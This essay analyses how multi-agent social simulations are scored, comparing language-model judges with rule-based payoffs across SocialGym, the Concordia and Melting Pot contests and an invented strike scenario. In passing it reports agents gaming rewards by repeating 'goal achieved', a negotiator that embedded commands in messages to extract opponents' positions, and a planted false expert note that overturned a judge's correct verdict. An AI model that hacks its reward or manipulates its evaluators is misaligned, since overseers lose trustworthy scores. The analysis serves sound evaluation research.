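Anchors also need human scores, because drift can make a judge more accurate. If careful raters gave the 40 strike transcripts an average of 6.3, the March judge scored them too low on average and the June judge's average is right. The team should then correct the comparison by adding 0.5 to March's score instead of subtracting it from June's. Human scores can also go out of date through criteria drift, so the raters have to score the anchors again whenever the team revises its rubric.

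The anchors must also resemble the new episodes. GPT-5.5's shift was 0.45 on Zhang and Yang's anchors but 0.73 on the larger pool. If the strike anchors understated the judge's shift in the same proportion, the judge would account for about 0.8 points, and the agents would have become slightly less cooperative. A team that still has all its March transcripts can have the June judge score all of them instead of relying on such a small sample.

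## Do the two methods agree when they score the same games?

When a game has fixed rules, code records how each episode ended, so a researcher can give the transcripts to a judge and count how often it favours the same players as the rules do. In SocialGym, a tournament of 22 games between ten models, He and colleagues did this and found high agreement on who won. Their comparison barely tests whether the two methods agree on who cooperated.

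### 15,501 pairs of players

The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that did not play in the tournament. It read the full transcripts of all 4,588 episodes and scored every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. For the 18 competitive games, He and colleagues took every pair of players who finished the same episode with different payoffs. A pair counted as 1 if the judge gave the player with the higher payoff the higher overall score, 0.5 if it scored them equally, and 0 otherwise. Agreement averaged 92.5% over 15,501 pairs.

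The goal-completion mark accounted for much of this agreement. A player's goal in a competitive game is usually to win, so the mark is close to a direct judgment of the result. Without it, agreement fell to 81.0%, compared with about 50% for random scores.

The ten models' average scores followed the Elo ranking even more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.95 without goal completion. I find these two figures less impressive than they look, because the models differ widely in ability. They range from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, and the tournament separated 38 of the 45 possible pairings with 95% confidence. Almost any score that tracks general ability will rank them in roughly the right order. The judge's marks for believability alone correlate with the Elo ranking at about 0.95. ToMBench, a multiple-choice test about what people in short stories know and believe, reaches 0.89, although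 it involves no games.

The four models in the middle are a harder test because only 22 Elo points separate the highest from the lowest, so the highest would be expected to beat the lowest only about 53% of the time. The judge's averages rank Gemma3-12B above Qwen3-32B and the Elo ratings reverse them, but the gaps are too small for either order to mean much.

General ability can't explain the agreement on individual pairs, though. When two models' ratings were more than 30 points apart, the stronger one won only about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge that just recognised the stronger model would therefore agree with the payoff rule much less than 81% of the time, so this judge must have used something in the episode itself.

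The judge may simply have based its scores on the game's result, which the transcripts included. Leaving out goal completion doesn't remove the problem, because a judge that has read the result may also give the winner higher scores for other qualities.

Studies from other fields suggest that judges find such information hard to ignore. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but a false note from a supposed expert still led it to fail the run, with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested the effect of leaving an earlier score in the judge's prompt. The study tried an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning on only one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect.

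### Who won and who cooperated

Even if the judge had worked out every result for itself, its agreement with the rules would say little about cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma, one of the 18 competitive games, makes this clear. Suppose players $i$ and $j$ play several rounds, and each round they either cooperate or defect. Let $a$ be the number of rounds in which only $i$ defects and $b$ the number in which only $j$ does. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $T$, and the cooperator gets $S$, which is less. Rounds in which both make the same choice add equally to both totals, so

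$$u_i - u_j = (T - S)(a - b)$$

The player who finishes ahead is therefore always the one who defected more often, so a good judge of cooperation would give the other player the higher score and disagree with the results in every pair.

The comparison excludes pairs with equal payoffs. Two players who both cooperate throughout tie, as do two who both defect throughout, so neither the best nor the worst outcome for the pair counts. The tournament included about 18,500 comparisons between different models across all 18 games, and roughly one in six seem to have been ties. The strike example has the same structure, since a worker who goes to work always finishes ahead of the strikers.

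The judge also scored the four games about cooperation and coordination, but He and colleagues did not compare those scores with the game results. Comparing them with the published win rates would not help much. In the Public Goods game, four players pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally, so under the usual rules whoever pays in less finishes ahead. A judge that agreed with the win rates would therefore give higher scores to players who paid in less. Gemma3-4B never finished ahead of anyone in 54 episodes, which means that no other player ever paid in more than it did, while GPT-5-mini finished ahead in 69% of its comparisons.

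Broken promises and deceit had practically no effect on the agreement either, because the judge gave almost every player 0 for social rules.

Secret keeping is the only conduct that He and colleagues measured with both fixed rules and a judge. In the word game Chameleon, for instance, code checked whether players gave away the secret word in their clues. The judge scored secret keeping in all six hidden-role games. Both kinds of score correlated fairly strongly with FANToM, a test of tracking who knows what in a conversation, and with PrivacyLens, a test of discretion (0.65 to 0.91 for the rule-based measures and 0.67 to 0.77 for the judge). Both correlated less with tests of general knowledge. These results are encouraging but only indirect evidence that the two methods agree, because they compare each method with outside tests and not with the other.

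### Good conversations and failed plans

The results are less favorable for everyday coordination. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents settle matters such as splitting a bill or booking shared equipment. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is correct in both. For example, Maya asks Leo for help with a presentation, and the right plan depends on whether she can attend, which at first only she knows. An agent that reassures Maya the same way in both versions, without finding out whether she can attend, must therefore fail at least one.

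After the conversation, each agent separately fills in a form stating what they agreed. A program checks that the forms match and that the plan meets both sides' private conditions. A model judge then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for example that neither agent falsely claimed the authority to approve it. Separately, the judge rates the conversation on SOTOPIA's dimensions.

Thirteen models each played 240 tasks. Of the 2,806 conversations that scored at least 8 out of 10 for goal completion, 1,010 (36%) failed one or both checks. The failure rate ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 70% for Qwen3-8B. The table shows the seven models that averaged more than 9.5 for goal completion.

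| Model | Goal completion | Plan passes the program's check | Plan passes both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.65 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.62 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 9.52 | 75.0% | 66.3% |

The rank correlation between goal completion and passing both checks is 0.78 across all thirteen models but only 0.25 among these seven. With the program's check alone, which involves no model judge, the correlations are 0.86 and 0.17. The seven models' success rates span 30 percentage points, but their average scores from the judge are all within a quarter of a point. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a similar problem in another field, where a chat test correlated poorly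 with other benchmarks because every model scored 90 to 95% on it.

The two methods can disagree without the judge being wrong, because goal completion concerns one character's goal, while a valid plan has to suit both. For example, a buyer can get everything she wanted in a deal that breaks the seller's limit. Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the thirteen models, always played the other character, so it may have caused some of the failures. The judge, Qwen3.8-Max, was also a contestant. It ranked itself fourth for goal completion but came seventh by successful plans, though it overrated Luna more than itself.

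The program's check seems sound, at least on a small sample. Two human experts reviewed 48 conversations, and their verdicts on whether the plan worked matched the program's every time. They agreed with the judge on 82% of its verdicts about whether the conversation supported the plan.

The judge could also find faults that the program missed. In one conversation, two people who wanted the same table gave times that did not overlap. The tested agent wrongly said that they did, and its partner accepted this, yet both forms ended up with a workable plan. The program passed the plan even though the conversation did not support it. Such failures were common when a version of Qwen3-8B that Kang and colleagues had trained on such tasks had to divide a resource. It reached a valid split in 77.5% of tasks but passed both checks in only 17.5%, so the program alone would have scored it more generously.

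*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) provides some coarser evidence from bargaining. A judge chose which of two negotiations was better for the buyer. It preferred the paper's own method to two others, including in 94.4% of comparisons with one of them in a market with deceptive sellers. The paper reports that its method also did better on a calculated utility score. However, the prompt told the judge to consider the outcome, and the judge and the utility score could agree on which method is best but still disagree about individual negotiations.

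An agreement in conversation may also come to nothing. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level*, gave characters in a simulated town tasks such as getting people to a party. GPT-3.5 checked sampled conversations for what the task required, such as a clear time and place, and code checked who turned up in full simulations. The best agent, GPT-4 with an added planning step, succeeded in 81.2% of the conversations but averaged only 0.55 out of 1 in the simulations. (These were different episodes, and only the simulations gave partial credit, so the gap is not an error rate.)

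In one simulation, a character named Wolfgang got several friends to agree to exercise with him in the park at 6 am, but most of them did not wake up until 7. A judge that read the conversation could have correctly reported an agreement, but counting that agreement as a successful outing would have been a mistake.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines hidden results, a question about cooperation and closely matched agents, but the strike scenario could. On the morning of the strike, each worker would privately choose STRIKE or WORK from a list, and code would store the choice. The game master would then narrate the morning in prose. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses a similar separation in a trading game, where agents make binding offers apart from their messages, so code can compute the payoffs without interpreting text.

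The judge would read each episode in three versions:

- one with the conversation and the narrated morning, but without the stored choices, the number of strikers or anyone's pay,
- one that adds the true choices and payoffs,
- one that adds false ones.

The gap between the first two would measure how much the judge depends on a stated result. The third would test whether the judge detects a stated result that contradicts the story. A fourth version could stop after the evening's talk, to test how much the judge infers from promises alone. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) provides a suitable template. A model reads the dialogue from a round of the prisoner's dilemma and predicts whether a player will cooperate, and only then is shown the player's choice.

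Deleting the final score is not enough to hide a result from a judge, because players may thank each other for holding out or claim success. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* lists cases in which agents exploited the reward by repeating phrases such as "goal achieved", which a judge might believe.

The judge would have to decide whether each worker cooperated, rather than who did best. Raw agreement could still be misleading. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, 94.4% of the choices that followed a message in one set of games were cooperative. A judge that always answered "cooperated" would be right about 94.4% of those choices, which is higher than SocialGym's 92.5%. Promises were also a weak guide. Cooperation was only 2.6 percentage points more common after messages that contained a promise,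 and 7.5 points more common in another set of games. The experiment therefore needs plenty of uncooperative choices, including some by agents who had promised to cooperate, and it should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each agent.

Comparing closely matched agents also requires many episodes. *STRABLE* (2026), a study of benchmarks for tabular data, derives that once two benchmarks are large, the disagreement between their rankings depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose one agent strikes in 50% of episodes and another in 55%. Even with perfect records, each agent needs about 800 episodes before the difference is twice its standard error. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would shrink the measured difference to 3 percentage points, and each agent would then need more than 2,000 episodes. SocialGym has 54 episodes per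 model in most games, which is far too few for such a comparison within a single game.

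## How do scoring errors change contest rankings?

Agents on either side of a contest's cut-off often have nearly the same score, so an error too small to affect a research finding can decide who reaches the final. The 2024 Concordia Contest is a useful case because Smith and colleagues ranked the same entries by five methods, then had the leading ones play again in a final.

### The 2024 Concordia Contest

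The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted an agent for the final evaluation. Every agent had to run on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and the teams supplied the code around it, such as the memory, the prompts and any calculations. Requiring the same model stopped richer teams from winning with a better one. It probably also made the entries more alike than the ten models in SocialGym, so a scoring error could more easily hide the real differences between them. Gemma 2 is long out of date, so the contest is better evidence about scoring than about what current agents can do.

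The organisers wrote five kinds of scenario. Contestants on a reality show played short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Friends tried to agree on a pub, though some pubs closed unexpectedly. Fruit merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, and the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. Teams developed their agents on public versions, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out versions. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public versions, so they may have fitted their designs to those versions.

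Each scenario mixed copies of the focal agent, the one under evaluation, with background agents that the organisers had written. Most characters were copies of the focal agent in *resident* mode and background agents in *visitor* mode.

The two modes can reward opposite behaviour, as the invented five-worker strike shows. Suppose one team's design always strikes and another's always goes to work. In resident mode, four copies of a design join one background agent who always works. The copies get 12 each if they strike and 10 each if they work. In visitor mode, one copy joins four background agents who all strike. It gets 12 if it strikes and 22 if it works. Averaged over both modes, the design that works scores 16 and the one that strikes scores 12. If the organisers count wins instead, the designs tie because each wins one mode.

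The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, announced that submissions would be ranked by average returns. Smith and colleagues mainly used Elo ratings, which they found agreed closely with the averages. In the first stage, submissions played alongside the organisers' background agents, not against each other, so a win over another submission presumably meant scoring higher in a separate run of the same scenario.

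The five submissions with the highest Elo ratings went on to the final, along with the rational agent, one of the organisers' own baselines. The finalists played in scenarios with one another. The winner was cgcal. Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, designed it to look for common ground with other agents while still considering its own expected profit.

The average rescaled score was 0.426, but averages varied widely between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's results page, *Concordia Contest*, lists 15 submissions that did better than the highest baseline. Using a statistical model, Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better than the rational agent. Chance could produce the score differences that determine many of the places in between.

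### What the score stood for

Smith and colleagues describe the score in three ways: as the share of agents who cooperate, as individual returns, and as the output of a language-model reward model in each environment. They justify using individual returns by arguing that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well for themselves.

These descriptions are compatible if the share of cooperators was the ideal and the reward model produced individual returns as a proxy for it. The possible errors still differ, since a program that counts cooperators can misclassify a choice, while a reward model that scores a narrated outcome can also misrate how good that outcome was for the agent.

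The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* suggest a mixture of fixed rules and language models. Two components look like fixed rules: one for payoffs based on Schelling's two-curve diagram, and one for payoffs in coordination games, which can take account of friendships and rivalries. A third component keeps an inventory of what the characters own. The notes mention improvements to its "inventory calculation prompt", so a language model evidently helped work out who owned what. A component that tracks agreements was added in the same release as the village scenario, but the notes don't explain how it decides that two elders have agreed.

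The contest used release 1.8.9 of the Concordia library. Neither the paper nor the release notes specify what that release computed by rule in each scenario and what it left to a model.

The rule-based components also had bugs. In October 2024, during the contest, the developers fixed one that crashed the inventory and Schelling components whenever an agent's attempted action contained a colon followed by a space. In November they fixed another that had kept some players from seeing the outcome of certain steps. An agent that cannot see the last outcome may well choose badly, and the rule will then compute the correct payoff for that choice. Both fixes came before release 1.8.9.

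Failed runs raise a similar problem when averages count them as the worst possible social performance. Smith and colleagues replaced any score of minus infinity, which presumably marked a technical failure, with the scenario's lowest possible score before averaging.

### The leader that finished last

Besides Elo, Smith and colleagues ranked the submissions by three voting methods, which treat the results as ballots:

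- Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head.
- Ranked Pairs accepts the clearest head-to-head results first and skips any that contradict the order built so far.
- Iterative maximal lotteries finds the agent, or the random mixture of agents, that no rival beats on average, then removes it and repeats.

They also tried an experimental method without aggregation, which counts every run as a separate ballot instead of first combining the runs of each scenario. The table gives the finalists' places among all 26 agents in the first stage, with "=" for a tie, and then their places by Elo in the final.

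| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without aggregation | Final, by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 |

Cgcal, the eventual winner, ranked anywhere from joint second to thirteenth in the first stage, depending on the method used to combine the results. (Smith and colleagues write that it never ranked in the top five at that stage, but their tables place it there under three of the five methods.) Every method used the same first-stage results, so a change of scorer can't explain the differences.

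The choice of method also affected which agents could win. If the organisers had picked the finalists by Ranked Pairs, or without aggregation, cgcal would have missed the final. Under maximal lotteries, the loss aversion agent, which finished third overall, would have missed it. Even by Elo, only four points separated the fifth-placed agent from the sixth, which gives the higher-rated agent an expected win rate of 50.6%.

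Elo ratings average 1500 within each group of competitors, so an agent's rating usually drops when it faces a stronger field, as in the final. The baseline competed in both stages, so each agent's lead over it is a better comparison across stages than its raw rating.

| Agent | Elo lead over the baseline, first stage | Elo lead over the baseline, final |
|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 87 | 102 |
| fluffyagent | 100 | 79 |
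| Loss aversion agent | 85 | 74 |
| super_agent | 89 | 17 |
| Megamind | 111 | −26 |

Three of the five kept most or all of their lead, so the change in rankings came mostly from Megamind and super_agent falling. In the first stage, Megamind had beaten all 25 other agents head to head. Its designers built it to choose among several "expert" personalities based on how the other agents had behaved so far. That may work better against the organisers' background agents, which followed patterns such as naive altruism or stubbornness, than against other finalists, but nobody seems to have tested this.

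Megamind's last place also depends partly on the use of Elo. All three voting methods ranked it fourth in the final, ahead of super_agent and the baseline, and by Copeland's count it beat both head to head. An agent can beat two opponents and still have the lowest Elo rating if it wins those matchups narrowly and loses heavily to the other three.

The scoring may have changed too. Twenty teams answered a survey after the contest, and the problems they reported included mid-contest changes to the evaluation model, which disrupted their performance baselines. In their summary, Smith and colleagues don't say when the changes happened or whether the model ran the agents, narrated the events or computed the scores. The organisers could have checked whether the scoring standard had changed by scoring the same anchor transcripts before and after each change to the model.

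No published test isolates the scorer's effect on rankings. The agents' partners and rivals changed between the first stage and the final, and chance may have affected the two stages differently, so the ranking reversals cannot be attributed to scoring error, though it may have contributed.

### From a wrong score to a wrong rating

Elo uses only which of two agents scored higher, not by how much. If a scorer mistakenly gives everyone in an episode the same bonus, comparisons between agents in that episode don't change.

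The same cancellation can happen when a fixed rule is applied to a wrong entry. When the extraction step misreads Dev as having worked, Ana, Ben, Carla and Emil each lose 12, so the comparisons among those four stay the same. Only Dev's comparisons change. He ties with Ana instead of finishing 10 behind her, and he beats Ben instead of tying with him.

When designs play in separate runs, a scoring error in one run can change their ranking. Suppose two teams' designs each play Ana in separate runs, and in both runs Ana goes to work while three others strike. Both designs should get 22. If the extraction misreads Dev's choice in only one run, the design in that run gets 10 and loses a comparison that should have been a tie.

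A model judge can cause the same problem if it scores one run more generously because, for example, the run ends with the workers celebrating. Concordia's first stage apparently compared separate runs, so an error affecting only one run could change a result.

If the scorer adds the same bonus to every run of a scenario, the bonus cancels when agents are compared, even across separate runs. A reward model that scored every run too high by the same amount could therefore have raised the contest's 0.426 average without affecting any Elo rating. A bonus can affect the ratings, however, if the scale has a maximum. On a scale that stops at 10, a two-point bonus turns an 8 and a 9 into two 10s, so the better agent's win becomes a tie.

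#### Random reversals

Suppose agent A truly beats agent B in a share $p$ of their matches, and the scorer reverses each result at random with probability $e$. A keeps most of its wins and picks up some of B's, so its recorded win rate is

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

The Elo gap that corresponds to a win rate is

$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This table assumes that A's true win rate is 0.60. The last column gives the approximate number of matches A needs for its lead over an even record to reach twice the standard error.

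| Share of results reversed | Recorded win rate | Elo gap | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 70 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 56 | 150 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 42 | 270 |

Random reversals bring the two agents' ratings closer together, but the better agent, A, still has the higher expected rating as long as the reversal rate $e$ is below one half. A short contest may still rank the agents in the wrong order. Over 100 matches, A's chance of winning fewer than half is about 2% with perfect scoring and about 10% when 20% of the results are reversed.

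In practice $e$ varies from pair to pair, because a small error reverses a result only if the two scores are close. Suppose each run's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true scores differ by 0.2, the scorer will reverse about one result in 400. If they differ by 0.05, it will reverse about one in four. Reversals are therefore most common between agents with similar scores, such as those competing for the last place in a final.

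Scoring errors affect average scores and Elo ratings differently. If the scorer overrates one run by half the scale, the agent's average can rise noticeably, but the most the error can do to its Elo rating is turn that run's comparisons into wins. When agents are closely matched, many tiny errors may cancel out in the average and still change who wins a large share of the comparisons.

#### One-sided reversals

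Errors that favour one agent are more dangerous. Suppose A truly wins 45% of its matches against B, but A writes so warmly about its failures that the judge turns 20% of its losses into wins. The judge reverses none of A's wins. A's recorded win rate is then

$$0.45 + 0.20 \times 0.55 = 0.56$$

A should be 35 Elo points behind B but instead appears 42 points ahead. The judge reversed only 11% of all results, so its accuracy is 89%. The random scorer with $e = 0.1$ has almost the same accuracy, but it still ranked the better agent higher.

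Even fewer reversals can change a ranking. A judge that reverses one in eleven of A's losses brings the two level. The same formula shows roughly how fragile each contest result was. Cgcal was 24 points behind Megamind in the first stage, which corresponds to winning 46.6% of their matches. A scorer that wrongly turned one in fifteen of cgcal's losses into wins would have closed that gap. Reversing just over 1% of the sixth-placed agent's losses would have closed the four-point gap between fifth and sixth place.

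The reversal in the final was much larger. Cgcal finished 128 points ahead of Megamind, which corresponds to winning about 68% of their matches. If Cgcal's true win rate was still 46.6%, the scorer would have had to record nearly 40% of its losses as wins, without recording any of its wins as losses, to produce that gap. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Elo's formula describes the results well and ignores chance. Still, a one-sided scoring error probably doesn't explain the whole change.

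### Exact scores in the Melting Pot contest

The Melting Pot contest, a forerunner of the Concordia Contest, placed agents in simulated physical environments where code could record what each agent earned, so scoring didn't depend on a model's reading of a story. The organisers took the average return of the focal agents and rescaled it so that an entry scored 1 if it matched the best baseline and 0 if it matched the worst.

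In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest results. Twenty-three teams had taken part, each with up to three entries in the last phase. The organisers had tested the entries on 51 held-out scenarios, and most entries played 80 episodes.

The reanalysis uses labels for the prosocial abilities each scenario requires, such as following a convention. From each entry's scores, a statistical model estimates the entry's strength in each ability and a *base chance*, which reflects how likely the entry is to score well when a scenario requires none of them. Suppose two entries have the same average score, but one earns its points in scenarios that require cooperation and the other in scenarios that do not. The contest would rank them equally, but the model would give the second a higher base chance and lower ability estimates.

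The top entries tended to have a high base chance, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger estimated prosocial abilities. The contest's organisers had reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular environments. Tešić and colleagues conclude that at least one top team may have optimised for conditions in which cooperation was unnecessary.

The evidence for this is indirect. The estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues recommend making more comprehensive and less redundant. A high base chance also doesn't show that an entry was unable to cooperate, only that it did well where nothing called for cooperation. But if the estimates are right, the contest gave its top places partly for the wrong skill, even though code computed every score. Similarly, the invented free rider in the strike outscores the striker, averaging 16 to 12, although the arithmetic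 is correct.

Some Concordia teams also designed their agents around the contest's format. Sherlock looked for likely collaborators among the other characters and switched strategy between resident and visitor mode. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Sherlock ranked 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th out of 26 by Elo.

Smith and colleagues applied the same kind of statistical model to the Concordia results and found that persuasion was the main ability separating the top agents from the baseline. This looks more encouraging than the Melting Pot result, because persuasion is useful in a strike or a negotiation. However, the persuasion estimate comes from the agents' scores in scenarios that call for persuasion. If a language model helped compute those scores and was itself swayed by persuasive talk, the estimate would count some of an agent's success at persuading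 the scorer as success at persuading the other characters.

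## How should a simulation be scored, and how can the scores be checked?

A team that uses both fixed rules and language models, as the Concordia Contest seems to have done, must decide what each will score. In the simulated strike, code can compute the wages. A language model can look for promises by answering closed questions about the transcript, and a payoff rule can turn the answers into a score. Whether Carla still trusts Ana is a matter of judgement, so it needs a rating, which the team should publish separately.

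### Matching the method to the outcome

Code should count anything that agents choose from a list or that the program tracks, such as money, votes or fish. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of role-playing models, describes rule-based scores as cheap, stable and free of a judge's random variation. It also notes that a model can remember the right plot choices without playing the character well.

Designers can often make promises countable too. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), five agents played repeated games, and the researchers recorded each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action. Code could then count how often agents broke their announcements, and how many of those announcements had already differed from the plan. If Ana plans to work but announces that she will strike, she lied, whereas if she plans and announces a strike but then goes to work, she changed her mind. *Cheap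 Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigns the announcements, so every model has the same opportunities to profit from breaking one. This makes the comparison fairer, but the agents never decide whether to make a promise.

Picking an announcement from a list, however, is a poor substitute for giving a rousing speech, so a team that wants to study persuasion has to let its agents write freely and then extract the promises from the text.

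Ratings should be reported separately from points because the two can conflict. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents that contest participants had designed. They measured how much value each agent claimed for itself and how the other side rated the experience. The agent that claimed the most put commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, and its ratings were in the lowest 4% of the field. The agent with the best combined results was at the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for ratings. A contest scored on points alone would have rewarded the first agent, which is the wrong choice at least for anyone who has to deal with the same people again. The raters were language models, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.54 with people's, so they are a rough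 guide to how a person would have felt.

Some qualities are also harder to rate than others. The linguists who checked Fu and colleagues' simulated town had an agreement score of 0.87 on one dimension but only 0.58 on empathy, where 1 means perfect agreement. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a simulation of legal witnesses, code checks for repetition, a model judge scores everything else, and human annotators independently score a sample. Where the judge and the annotators agree poorly, the researchers sensibly describe the judge's results without treating them as evidence.

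### Closed questions followed by a rule

Suppose Ana makes her promise in conversation, so code cannot simply look it up. These are four numbered lines from an invented transcript:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| 12 | Ana tells the other four that she will be on the picket line at seven, whatever happens. |
| 13 | Carla admits that she had meant to go to work, and says she will strike after all. |
| 21 | Ana wishes everyone good night. |
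| 27 | Ana clocks in at seven. From her bench she can hear the others chanting. |

A language model answers three questions about Ana. It has to choose from the permitted answers and cite the line that supports its choice.

| Question | Permitted answers | Answer | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ana promise to strike? | Yes, no, unclear | Yes | 12 |
| Did she withdraw the promise before the morning? | Yes, no, unclear | No | None |
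| What did she do in the morning? | Struck, worked, unclear | Worked | 27 |

Code does the rest. Let $b_i$ be 1 if worker $i$ promised to strike, did not withdraw the promise and went to work, and 0 otherwise. If $u_i$ is the ordinary payoff and $d$ is the deduction for a broken promise, the score is

$$v_i = u_i - d\,b_i$$

Ana's ordinary payoff is 22. After a deduction of $d = 12$ for her broken promise, she scores 10, less than the 12 Ben gets for keeping his word. Emil, who promised nothing, keeps his 22. The size of the deduction is a value judgement, so the team should also publish Ana's payoff of 22 and her one broken promise separately. Readers who prefer a different deduction can then recalculate the score.

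With these questions, the rousing speech can do little to influence the result, and a critic can check both cited lines in seconds. Some evidence from another field suggests that concrete questions help. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses model judges to assess simulated computer environments, and different judges produced very similar rankings. The paper attributes this mainly to giving the judges a concrete reference to compare with, instead of abstract qualities to assess.

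If the program stored Ana's choice that morning, code should fill in the third answer. For systems that rely on a model's verdicts, Wahi recommends that a failed mechanical check override the model's approval, and never the reverse. In the strike, a stored WORK would decide the answer even if the transcript warmly describes Ana's solidarity.

This method still makes mistakes. Readers can check a "yes" against the line the model cites, but a "no" has no such line, so if the model overlooks a sentence in which Ana takes her promise back, only someone who rereads the whole transcript will notice. Conditional promises are also difficult. If Ana had said she would strike provided that Emil did, whether she broke her promise would depend on his choice. And if the game master narrated the wrong event, the model will extract a false fact even when it reads the transcript correctly.

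Small error rates also add up. If a model gets each of five workers' mornings right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in only 86% of episodes.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, used a similar method on the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate freely and then submit written orders. One call to GPT-4o looked for promises in the messages, and a second compared them with the orders that followed. By this count, four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average.

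To check the labels, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o label 50 messages at three temperature settings. The results matched 84% of the time, but kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.5. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. The check compared GPT-4o only with itself, so it can't show whether the labels were right.

Some of the apparent betrayals may have been mistakes. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but a failure to act counted as a broken promise, and models not trained for Diplomacy often write invalid support orders. For the same reason, the question about Ana's morning should have a separate answer for a worker who tried to reach the picket line but could not.

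### Safeguards tested in other fields

The following safeguards were tested on code review, chatbot answers and software tasks, not on social simulations. The results are useful for choosing which safeguards to try in a simulation, but they are weaker evidence of how well those safeguards would work there.

The easiest safeguard is to have the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi reported six rounds of work on a judge that rated 54 collections of code. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions lowered exact agreement with the reference scores from 46.3% to 42.6%. Moving the reasons ahead of the score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised agreement to 51.9%.

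These percentages correspond to 25, 23 and 28 collections, so the gain over the original prompt was only three collections, and people had scored only 15 of the 54. But the change takes almost no extra effort, and judges that follow SOTOPIA's format already write their reasons first.

Several judges can also divide the scoring. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), ten judges each scored a different quality of chatbot answers, such as truthfulness or clarity. A plain average of the ten scores explained 50% of the variation in preferences, and a model trained to combine them explained 58%.

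The researchers then simulated five distortions of the judges' rubrics, making the judges too harsh, too generous or reluctant to give extreme scores, or shifting all their scores up or down. The plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power. The trained combinations stayed fairly stable because they learn each judge's scale from labelled examples, so a team would probably need new labels whenever a judge's scale changed.

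The distortions never changed the order in which a judge ranked the answers, so the experiment did not test errors that do, such as ranking agent B higher because of its persuasive excuses. The preference labels also came from a language model playing 14 characters, from a child to a chief executive, rather than from people. When the researchers distorted half of these labels, the trained combinations explained less than 40% of the variation.

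A judge with tools, such as database access, can check facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested whether this protects a judge from a false hint. Four judges assessed software tasks with and without a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. In the database example mentioned earlier, one such note caused the fall from 0.99 to 0.70, even though the judge had checked the facts. Across five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

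The two Claude judges deferred to the note more often after longer investigations. In at least two-thirds of their harmful reversals, they had reached the right conclusion before deferring. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut one judge's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also cut the share of its wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

In a simulation, a false hint could come from the game master's closing summary, an agent's claim that it succeeded, or an earlier judge's score. A team can keep some of these out of the judge's prompt. If the program has stored a fact, looking it up with code is safer than relying on a judge to check it and then base its score on the result.

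### Correcting a cooperation rate with human labels

To find out how wrong the remaining scores are, a team needs people to label a sample of episodes as cooperative or uncooperative. (Where the program stored the agents' choices, those can serve as the labels.) A comparison with the judge's verdicts then gives the judge's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$. Solving the earlier formula for the reported rate $q$ gives the true rate:

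$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

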